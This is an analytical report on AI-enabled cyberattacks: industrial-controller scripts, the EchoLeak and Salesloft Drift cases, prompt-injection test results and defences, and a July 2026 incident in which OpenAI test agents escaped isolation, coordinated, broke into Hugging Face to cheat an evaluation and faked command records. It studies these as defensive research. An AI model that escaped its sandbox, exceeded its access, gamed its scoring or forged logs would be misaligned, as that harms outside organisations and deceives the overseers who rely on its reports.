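In August, five agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States, which run industrial machinery. The scripts use a public programming library and known weaknesses, and can read and change a controller's memory and program. The agencies think the attackers are exploring targets and preparing for later disruption. A summary by George Mason University's Center for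 Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI also describes testing rather than confirmed destruction. A script that can write to a controller removes one technical barrier, but its user still has to know what to write, which they could learn by reading the controller's memory over several months.

Other attackers have already caused disruption without any reported help from AI. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* describes an April advisory, updated in July, on Iranian-affiliated attackers who tampered with internet-connected controllers and with what operators saw on their screens. Victims suffered stoppages and financial losses, but the advisory recorded no catastrophic physical failure. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that a July attack, also with signs of Iranian involvement, reached the control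 systems of 30 community water systems in Minnesota.

The evidence on whether AI can help attackers with the physical process itself comes from tests. The security company Frenos had ten models plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans about 90% of the time, compared with 36% for the best open-weight model. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have, the kinds of mistakes that would stop a real attack.

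The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton went further and tested two unnamed models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the models met their objectives in all eight scenarios. In one, they went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, an agent took control of a robotic arm, mapped its safety zones and limits of movement, and moved it. When a change to an operator's screen had no effect, the agents found that they had edited the wrong version and corrected the mistake.

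This is the best evidence so far that models can do some of the specialist work, and it is consistent with the later version of Mythos Preview completing AISI's simulated industrial site. But people approved every exploit and physical action, and moving an arm safely is much easier than knowing how to wreck a chemical process. Some defences also held, such as a motor set to local control that ignored a remote command to start. Both Frenos and Booz Allen sell security services, so they benefit from alarming results.

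### High losses at one site, limited reach

Industrial attacks stand out for the loss per victim. Backups can't repair a cracked turbine, and a replacement may take months to arrive. The longest shutdown in the SANS survey lasted a year, and 13% of respondents said an incident had affected safety, up from 8% the year before. A shutdown also disrupts whatever customers use the plant's power, heat or water for.

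An attack on industrial systems usually reaches fewer targets, because a method that would damage one plant may do nothing at the next. The Polish attackers reached 30 farms through weaknesses the sites shared, such as gateways without a second login check and unchanged passwords, but the effects there were limited. Stopping the turbine took a week of study at a single plant. At that pace, a team could prepare attacks on about 50 plants a year. If AI cut the work to a day, the team could prepare about 350, and differences in equipment between plants would protect owners much less.

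Standard equipment removes some of that protection even without AI. Yeni Şafak mentions a recent case in France where hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems to spoil food and start fires. Refrigerators are simpler than power stations, and if many chains buy the same controllers, an attacker who learns to damage one shop's stock can repeat the attack at other shops that use them.

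## AI agents with access to company systems: EchoLeak and Salesloft Drift

Attacks through AI agents become a bigger risk as more companies adopt AI, unlike attacks on PHP or power stations. Two cases from 2025 show how an AI product can expose the data of the companies that use it. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, that could have let an outsider steal a company's data by sending one email. In the Salesloft Drift breach, attackers stole access tokens from the supplier of an AI chat product and used them to get into the records of hundreds of client organisations, without manipulating the AI.

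### How planted text turns an agent against its owner

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the material it is working on as one stretch of text. Prompt injection works because the model can treat a sentence in an email as an instruction from the user. In older software, an attacker can similarly type database commands into a web form, but programmers can prevent this by requiring the input to follow a strict format. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that ordinary language has no such format to check.

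An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent reads text from outsiders, has access to private information and can send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. A chatbot that browses the web but can't open company files has nothing confidential to leak. If an agent reads only documents written by trusted staff, outsiders can't insert instructions. An agent that can't send anything out might still mislead its user, but it can't leak data. Many useful jobs, however, need all three abilities. An agent that answers customers' emails has to read each email, look up the customer's account and send a reply.

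An agent that can delete, pay or edit can also do damage without sending data to anyone. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built test scenarios of this kind for *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In one, instructions in a marketing email make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the day's summary, so the user misses the deadline. In another, a coding agent asked to fix a bug adds a hidden way into the program.

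### EchoLeak

The security company Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Copilot could read whatever emails and files its user could read. An attacker could email an employee instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request to a person. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that made it search for relevant material, Copilot might retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents, follow the planted instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software would load the image automatically, sending the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

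Microsoft had a filter that looked for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a restriction that let the software load images only from approved websites. Aim Security's researchers got past all three. They could study each defence until they found a way around it, and then combine what they had learned. If three independent defences each stopped 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 would succeed, but that calculation assumes an attacker who tries only once.

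Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, about four months after receiving the report, and disclosed the flaw in June. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, the fix protected every customer at once without anyone having to install it. The flaw therefore left no unpatched systems like those that remain for PHP.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known prompt injection to cause data theft in a product that companies were using. But the only people known to have carried out the attack were researchers demonstrating that the theft was possible. Microsoft knew of no customer whose data had been stolen this way.

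The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that nobody was attacked than it would be for ransomware, which victims notice. The planted instructions could also make Copilot leave the email out of its answer, and the user would see at most a broken image. A related flaw called ShadowLeak was even harder for victims to spot. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The AI service's own servers sent out the stolen data, so an employer monitoring its own network and computers might record nothing. ShadowLeak's discoverers reported it in June 2025, it was fixed in early August, and no campaign against real victims has come to light.

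### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies use to deal with customers. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, bought it in 2024. Companies typically connect Drift to Salesforce, the cloud service where many keep their customer records, according to The Record. The connection depends on an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one service use another without asking for a password each time, so anyone who copies the token gets the same access.

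Mandiant investigated the breach and found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept program code, from March to June 2025. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that the attackers explored the Salesloft and Drift systems, got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that its customers had granted. In early September it was still unclear how they had got into the GitHub account.

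From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export contact details, support cases, sales records and other data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Stealing these credentials seems to have been the main purpose, since a password pasted into a support case might open a much more valuable system. The attackers also used tokens from a separate Drift connection to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens.

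According to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, and that a software tool had automated the theft from each one. The Hacker News (2025) reported that, by the time Salesloft published Mandiant's findings, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The true number of victims probably lies between the two, because some companies will have kept quiet and some of the 700 may have lost nothing. Neither number measures the severity of the losses, which might have ranged from a list of business contacts to the keys to a company's cloud servers.

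The attackers used Drift's access tokens for Salesforce, and the theft would have worked equally well if Drift had been a calendar or billing program with the same tokens. They did not trick the chatbot with a planted message or need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The theft counts as part of the agent attack surface only because companies had connected Drift to Salesforce to use an AI product. AI added to the risk to the extent that these companies would not otherwise have given another supplier access to their customer records.

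### Permission depth and number of customers

The two cases differ in what determines the size of the loss.

| | EchoLeak | Salesloft Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Instructions planted in an email | Stolen access tokens |
| Manipulation of the AI | Yes, by researchers | None |
| Limit on the loss per victim | What one Copilot user could read | What each company had let Drift access |
| Reach of one success | One organisation | Potentially more than 700 |
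| Known victims | None | 22 confirmed by September 2025 |

Permissions mainly affect how much each victim loses. EchoLeak would have harmed a company more if the employee using Copilot were the finance director rather than a trainee who could open only a few shared folders. An attacker could have sent the same email to many companies, but each email would have been a separate attempt with its own chance of failure.

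How far an attack through a supplier can spread depends on who the supplier's customers are. Once the attackers had Drift's tokens, they could get into one customer's systems after another without breaking into any of them directly. A company can decide how much access to give a supplier, but it can't control how many other companies also give the supplier access or how well the supplier protects the tokens.

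A hypothetical example shows how this changes the effect of adoption. Every company that adopts an AI product has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million through its supplier. In the first two rows, each company has its own supplier. In the last two, all the companies share one supplier, so a single break-in affects all of them.

| Hypothetical case | Adopters | Average break-ins a year | Loss from each break-in | Expected loss a year |
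|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate suppliers | 100 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Separate suppliers | 1,000 | 10 | $1 million | $10 million |
| One shared supplier | 100 | 0.01 | $100 million | $1 million |
| One shared supplier | 1,000 | 0.01 | $1 billion | $10 million |

Ten times as many adopters means ten times the expected loss in both arrangements. With separate suppliers, a typical year would have ten small break-ins instead of one, and annual losses would exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. With a shared supplier, break-ins would be as rare as before, but each would cause ten times the loss. An insurer could cover ten $1 million losses a year from ordinary premiums, but a break-in at the shared supplier would eventually lead to a $1 billion claim.

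Real losses may not grow in proportion to adoption. A supplier with 1,000 customers attracts more attackers than one with 100, though it can also spend more on security. Companies may also give their agents broader permissions as they come to rely on them. If ten times as many companies adopted the product and the loss per victim doubled, the expected loss would be 20 times as high.

Companies with different suppliers can also depend on the same underlying model. Dziemian and colleagues found general attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 warns that one text planted on a public web page could hijack any agent that reads it. The attacker would not have to know which companies those agents belong to. Such an attack would probably work less consistently than a theft of tokens, since a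 planted instruction works only if the agent follows it and has the necessary permissions.

In a 2025 survey by Singla and colleagues, cited by Dziemian and colleagues, 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business and 62% were experimenting with agents. These percentages are a poor guide to how much an attacker could steal, because an experiment can be anything from one programmer's coding assistant to an agent with access to every customer record.

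### Flaws in the software around agents

Agents also bring new software into a company, and researchers are finding flaws in it quickly. Google has counted 2,076 flaws since January 2025, but such totals depend heavily on what counts as AI software. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* reports 2,130 for 2025 alone, when Google counted fewer than 600. Trend Micro includes drivers for graphics processors, which explains at least part of the difference. In August 2026, the security company Expel was tracking more than 1,250 flaws in products from 50 suppliers.

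Attackers have used few of these flaws, as with software flaws in general. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that VulnCheck knew of 28 exploited flaws in AI systems and had itself observed activity against 10. Expel found evidence of exploitation for about 53 (4.2%) of the flaws it examined. That evidence includes published demonstrations and forecasts that attackers will use a flaw, so attackers have presumably used fewer in real attacks.

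Langflow, an open-source program for visually assembling AI agents from ready-made blocks, has been one of the main targets. Expel examined six of its flaws and found much the same mistake in all of them: Langflow ran code or workflows without properly checking who the user was or what they were allowed to run. In one set of attacks described by The Next Web, intruders combined two flaws to get in and collected credentials that probably gave access to paid AI services. They also installed software that mines cryptocurrency at the victim's expense and tried to move to other machines.

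LiteLLM is a gateway that lets a company's programs use models from more than 100 providers, so it often holds the keys to many paid accounts. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM and several other widely used code projects. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that TeamPCP planted a program that stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens, then worked with ransomware and extortion gangs to make money from them. Companies received the malicious code from a source they trusted, much as NotPetya's victims had. Help Net Security reports that attackers have also exploited an ordinary flaw in LiteLLM that lets them take over the server it runs on.

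Attackers can also get in through add-ons for agents. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers, often with permission to execute commands and open files. In early 2026, attackers distributed malicious packages disguised as OpenClaw "skills", which give the assistant new functions. VirusTotal now checks every skill published on OpenClaw's marketplace. This should catch some of these packages, but it can't protect people who install skills from elsewhere.

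In all of these attacks, the intruders used methods much older than language models, such as exploiting missing login checks and tampering with downloads. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had made no breakthrough in getting past the leading models' own security and were targeting the software and connections around them. Salesloft Drift is therefore a better example than EchoLeak of how companies have lost data through AI products so far. Prompt injection could become more important as agents get more permissions, depending partly on how well the models resist it.

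### What tests of prompt injection measure

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to carry out harmful actions. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out the action and, in nearly all scenarios, its final answer also had to give the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

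The researchers regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess both. But some features of the test lowered the rates. An attack counted as failed if the agent did the harm and then mentioned it to the user, even though the money or data might already have been gone. Attackers also couldn't adjust their approach over several exchanges.

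Anthropic used attacks from a later round of the competition to compare newer models. It selected 1,130 that had worked well across different models and kept them fixed. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within one attempt and within 15.

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

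Anthropic was testing its own models against a competitor's, but OpenAI reported a similar result for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The companies' results differ for the other versions of GPT-5.6. Luna was the most resistant of the three versions in OpenAI's tests, at 2.94%, and the least resistant in Anthropic's, at 43.9% within 15 attempts. A model's rank therefore depends a good deal on which attacks the tester chooses.

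Even a low success rate can produce many successful attacks when an attack takes almost no effort to repeat. A planted text that reached 10,000 agents would work about 20 times at a success rate of 0.2% and about 310 times at 3.1%. These figures are only rough illustrations, because agents with the same model and a similar task will tend to fail or resist together.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen, and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, 25 would have made success nearly certain. More than a fifth of the attacks still failed after 200 attempts, which suggests that some situations are much safer than others. In one restricted coding environment, the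 same model resisted every attempt.

Newer models do better here too. Anthropic had an automated attacker make 200 attempts in each of 14 screen-based scenarios, with no safeguards beyond the model itself. The attacker succeeded at least once in seven scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in one against Opus 5, with both models using extended reasoning. In coding, it still succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5, although only 0.56% of its attempts worked. A company that looked only at the per-attempt rate would underestimate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

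Companies choosing a model often can't make such comparisons. In May 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published tests for four ways of using its models, OpenAI for one, and Google for none with Gemini 3. Gray Swan has since repeated its competition several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further contest with prizes for attacks on complete agent products. Testing complete products should give a better idea of real risk, because the software around a model can block attacks that the model alone would not resist, or add weaknesses.

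### Defences and what they cost

Narrow permissions limit the damage even when an attack works. In the Drift breach, the stolen email tokens gave access only to the Google Workspace accounts that customers had specifically connected, not to other accounts at the same company. Larsen and colleagues found no sign that Workspace itself was compromised. If those customers had granted access to every mailbox, the same theft would have exposed far more.

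Restricting what an agent can read also makes it less useful. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly gave customers an option to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. This keeps an attacker's email away from internal documents, but if an employee asks for a summary of a negotiation, the summary may leave out everything the other side wrote.

Approval steps make a person confirm an action before the agent takes it. The time this takes depends on which actions need approval. In a hypothetical office, an agent takes 200 actions a day and a careful check takes 15 seconds. Checking every action would take 50 minutes a day. Checking only the ten that send, pay or delete something would take two and a half minutes, so people would be less likely to click "yes" without reading.

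Even a careful person can approve a harmful action, because an attacker can choose one that looks like part of the job. Dziemian and colleagues designed their harmful actions this way, and they consider agents' activity logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. An approval step also works only for actions that trigger it. EchoLeak would have sent the data out when the software loaded an image, which nobody had thought needed permission.

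Software can do some of the checking instead. Anthropic scans incoming material for planted instructions, and in a setting it calls auto mode, a classifier also blocks dangerous actions. Scanning alone cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 in coding from 0.56% to 0.18%. In the web browser tests, using both layers cut the rate from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8 and from 3.70% to zero for Opus 5. The Opus 4.8 result is more informative because the safeguards stopped almost every attack on a model that was easy to hijack without them.

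The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on Anthropic's test, in which no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios with ten attempts in each. The article also notes that OpenAI said in December that the problem might never be fully solved. Even with Anthropic's result, attacks could still work in as many as about 2% of similar scenarios. Anthropic also sells the product it tested. A classifier that blocks dangerous actions will sometimes block harmless ones too.

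A more thorough approach is to keep instructions and data apart by design. CaMeL, a system Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted material and extracts specific facts from it, but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each fact came from and applies a set of rules before every action. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an instruction planted in an email can't reach the model that writes the program and can only change one of the extracted facts.

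For example, if a user asks such an agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's email, planted text might make the second model extract the attacker's address instead. The rules can then stop the agent from sending a confidential report to an address that came from an untrusted message. They may also stop it when the address is genuine, which makes the agent less useful.

Researchers disagree about how large that loss is. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls it comparatively modest on a standard set of agent tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which reran CaMeL with newer models, found a much larger loss. In one category, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded against one model when the rules were switched off. Switching them on blocked every attack, but the system's usefulness collapsed. The paper also describes an alternative, Randori, that was nearly as secure without losing usefulness, though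 it was measured on test tasks rather than in a working company. *ToolFence* (2026) adds that CaMeL was much slower than simple filters.

Separating instructions from data is also not enough when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. For example, a user may ask an agent to read a bill and pay it as directed. If an attacker has changed the account number on the bill, the agent will pay the wrong person while doing what the user asked. A check outside the document, such as comparing the account number with earlier payments, would help more than a stricter boundary between instructions and data.

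None of these defences against planted text would have stopped the Salesloft Drift attackers, who bypassed the agent and used its tokens directly. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to replace exposed credentials and limit session length. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attackers also stole the tokens that renew access automatically, so the limit must cover those too. Shorter sessions mean that staff have to renew connections more often. Cancelling unused connections is less disruptive, and it ensures that a supplier has no working tokens for those connections to lose.

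## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In the Salesloft Drift breach, people used an AI product's tokens to steal data, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into a company without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when hundreds of the test agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials, private code and a few datasets, but did little known damage.

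### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues had used to compare models' skill at exploiting known flaws. An agent proves it has broken in by retrieving hidden data called a flag, and its instructions allow it to use only the flaw named in its task. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but both kinds of isolation failed.

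Some tasks had no solution, because the flaw couldn't lead to a break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked.

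OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters turned off.

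### From messages to a break-in

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that test agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start exchanging messages |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
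| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in to its own tests |

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found a message board that other agents had improvised. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some assigned work to others, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments that might help the group.

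About 700 agents took part in the attack. One agent worked out a way in and others copied it from the board, so most didn't have to find their own. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to holding administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

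According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and internal messaging. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar test, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

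Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, which kept the attack's reach small. Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, so a malicious change to something they download could have spread widely. One agent did edit a private code repository and propose the change for approval, but the change never went into use.

### Why the agents attacked

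OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. Hugging Face similarly called the whole intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" in a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR agrees that the agents wanted to cheat but thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scoring software to check how they got the flag. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find records there that would show them how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

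METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents kept going after they had the flags. It is based on the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. However, the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the reading, and they warn that it may have made errors they missed or been too charitable. OpenAI also set the period they could study and had the right to remove non-public information.

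METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The article also says the AI didn't know it was hacking, which is hard to reconcile with the transcripts.

### How the attack ended

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first refused to help because the requests contained real attack code, so the staff switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, running on their own machines. They closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials.

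The attack had mostly died down before Hugging Face cut off access. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators had all stopped by then. METR doesn't know why, but suspects some outside process ended their runs. It is therefore unknown how much further the agents would have gone.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already exchanging messages, but the staff decided to let the run continue. After the takeover of the internal service in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would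 have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Monitoring of this kind has to allow for agents that tamper with the evidence. METR found faked records of commands in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, although these cases were small experiments meant to fool the scoring software.

### Other intrusions by agents

The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents have also escaped isolated environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during security evaluations. The table lists cases in which the outside organisation is known or alleged.

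| Date in 2026 | Model developer | Setting | Organisations reached | Known or alleged effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI | Research run | Hugging Face | Use of exposed credentials to create a repository and a web application |
| July | OpenAI | Cyber evaluation | Hugging Face, plus accounts on four other services | Theft of credentials and private code, access to five customer datasets |
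| 20 September | OpenAI | Training run | An outside chatbot | Unauthorised use of the chatbot |
| 20 October | Google, according to the testers | Safety experiment by another company | Epoch AI | Attempts to get administrators' credentials and private test records |
| Various | OpenAI | Testing, according to California | RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites | Intrusions alleged in a lawsuit |

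The October case came to light in November. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a BleepingComputer report, says the research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. The company also told them never to give up. The agents probed Epoch AI's live website for ways in. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real server and went back to it. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

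California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those incidents public. IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says every large AI developer faces these risks, according to the business site Inc. Russia.

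### Attempts without a malicious person

In the earlier cases, someone decided to attack. A criminal or a spy chose to use a model, or planted text to hijack someone else's agent. Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, so the number of attempts no longer depends only on how many people want to break into things. For attacks that agents start themselves, it is roughly:

attempts = agent runs × share of runs that turn into an attack

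As a hypothetical example, if companies ran 10 million agent tasks a year and the agent tried to break into someone else's system in one of every million, there would be 10 attempts a year. At a billion tasks and the same share, there would be 1,000, even with no additional criminals. Better safeguards could cut the share by a factor of 100, bringing the number back to 10.

In this case, the model that can exploit the flaw is also the one a company has deployed, so a better model raises the success rate and wider use raises the number of attempts. A strong agent may also find a way out of an isolated environment that would contain a weaker one, in which case the owner's decision not to give it internet access offers less protection.

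The share also depends on what the agents can learn from each other. Attacks should be scattered across the year if agents work separately, but if they share a message board, one agent's discovery can lead hundreds of others to attack within hours. Even if the average rate is low, there could therefore be a small chance of a very large number of attempts against the same target.

Unlike criminals, these agents don't need to turn stolen data into money, and the threat of prison doesn't deter them. But their owner can switch them off once it knows what they are doing, as OpenAI eventually did. They also have no reason to maximise the damage, and agents that found nothing useful on Hugging Face tended to stop looking.

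They can still do damage by accident. On 4 July, agents sent so many requests to one of OpenAI's internal services that it stopped working. Similar traffic could interrupt an outside company's service even if the agents were only trying to get information from it.

### What this says about commercial use

The July agents differed greatly from OpenAI's commercial products. Most ran on an experimental model, all lacked the usual cyber filters, and some had much larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI sells to customers. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself after the incident, so the results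 are weak evidence of how well the safeguards would work against a different kind of failure.

An incident on 8 May suggests that the behaviour isn't confined to hacking tests. An agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open, so it tried to break into an internal service to get them, and failed. Missing files and broken links are common in office work, and a commercial agent may already have internet access and valid passwords, so it may not need to escape from anything. But this was a training run, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in this way.

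SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the remedies are familiar, such as limited permissions and short-lived credentials. The argument holds for the exposed credentials, which the agents relied on heavily. But these measures protect less well against unknown flaws, and the agents also found several of those.

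None of the incidents shows how often commercial agents try to exceed their access. The 700 attackers came from a test in which more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, and Trajectory Labs deliberately set an impossible task. California's figure of 80 incidents, even if correct, comes without the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Estimating the risk would require companies to publish how many tasks their agents carry out, with what access, and how often the agents try to exceed it.

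## Lloyd's payments scenario and whether AI could raise losses above the record

No cyber event on record has cost more than about $73 billion in 2025 dollars, and the evidence for that figure is weak. Insurers must still hold money for worse events, so they model attacks that have never happened. The London insurance market Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on the payments system that would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Whether AI makes losses that large more plausible depends on which obstacles it removes for attackers.

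### An attack on the payments system

In the scenario, attackers hide malicious code in software that financial firms use to confirm transactions and verify payments. A routine update carries the code into tens of thousands of networks, much as an update to M.E.Doc carried NotPetya. Customers can't pay for goods, banks can't clear payments, and banks stop lending to each other.

| Severity | Lost output over five years | Assigned probability |
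|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% |
| Severe | About $9 trillion (implied) | 0.50% |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% |

The $3.5 trillion is an average of the three severities, weighted by their probabilities. Lloyd's announcement gives no loss for the middle case, but the other figures imply about $9 trillion. The probabilities add up to 3.94%, and 3.94% of $3.5 trillion is about $138 billion, close to the $140 billion expected loss that Lloyd's reports.

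The announcement describes 3.32% as the chance over the next five years, but also as a 1-in-30-year event, which would make it the chance in a single year. A 3.32% chance over five years is closer to 1 in 150 years. The chance of seeing no such attack in 27 years would be about 34% if the combined risk were 3.94% a year, and about 80% if it were 3.94% every five years. The historical record fits the lower risk better, but it doesn't rule out the higher one.

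The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* casts doubt on whether the attack could happen. Payments run through several independent systems overseen by different organisations, and the scenario requires unprecedented attacks on all of them at once. The British government's worst case was an attack on a single network, and the government gave even that only a "remote chance". The Lloyd's scenario also assumes that the attackers can divert funds while banks can't clear payments. It is therefore more useful for estimating the cost of a long payments failure than for predicting whether someone could cause one.

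The $3.5 trillion and the $10 billion usually given for NotPetya also measure different things. The $3.5 trillion is lost gross domestic product (GDP), the gap between what economies produce after the attack and what they would have produced without it. It includes lost sales at shops that were not attacked and slower growth years later. The NotPetya figure mostly adds up what victims spent on repairs and lost while their business was interrupted. Repair work counts towards GDP, so some repair costs don't appear as lost output. The ratio of the two figures is therefore a poor guide to how much worse the payments attack would be.

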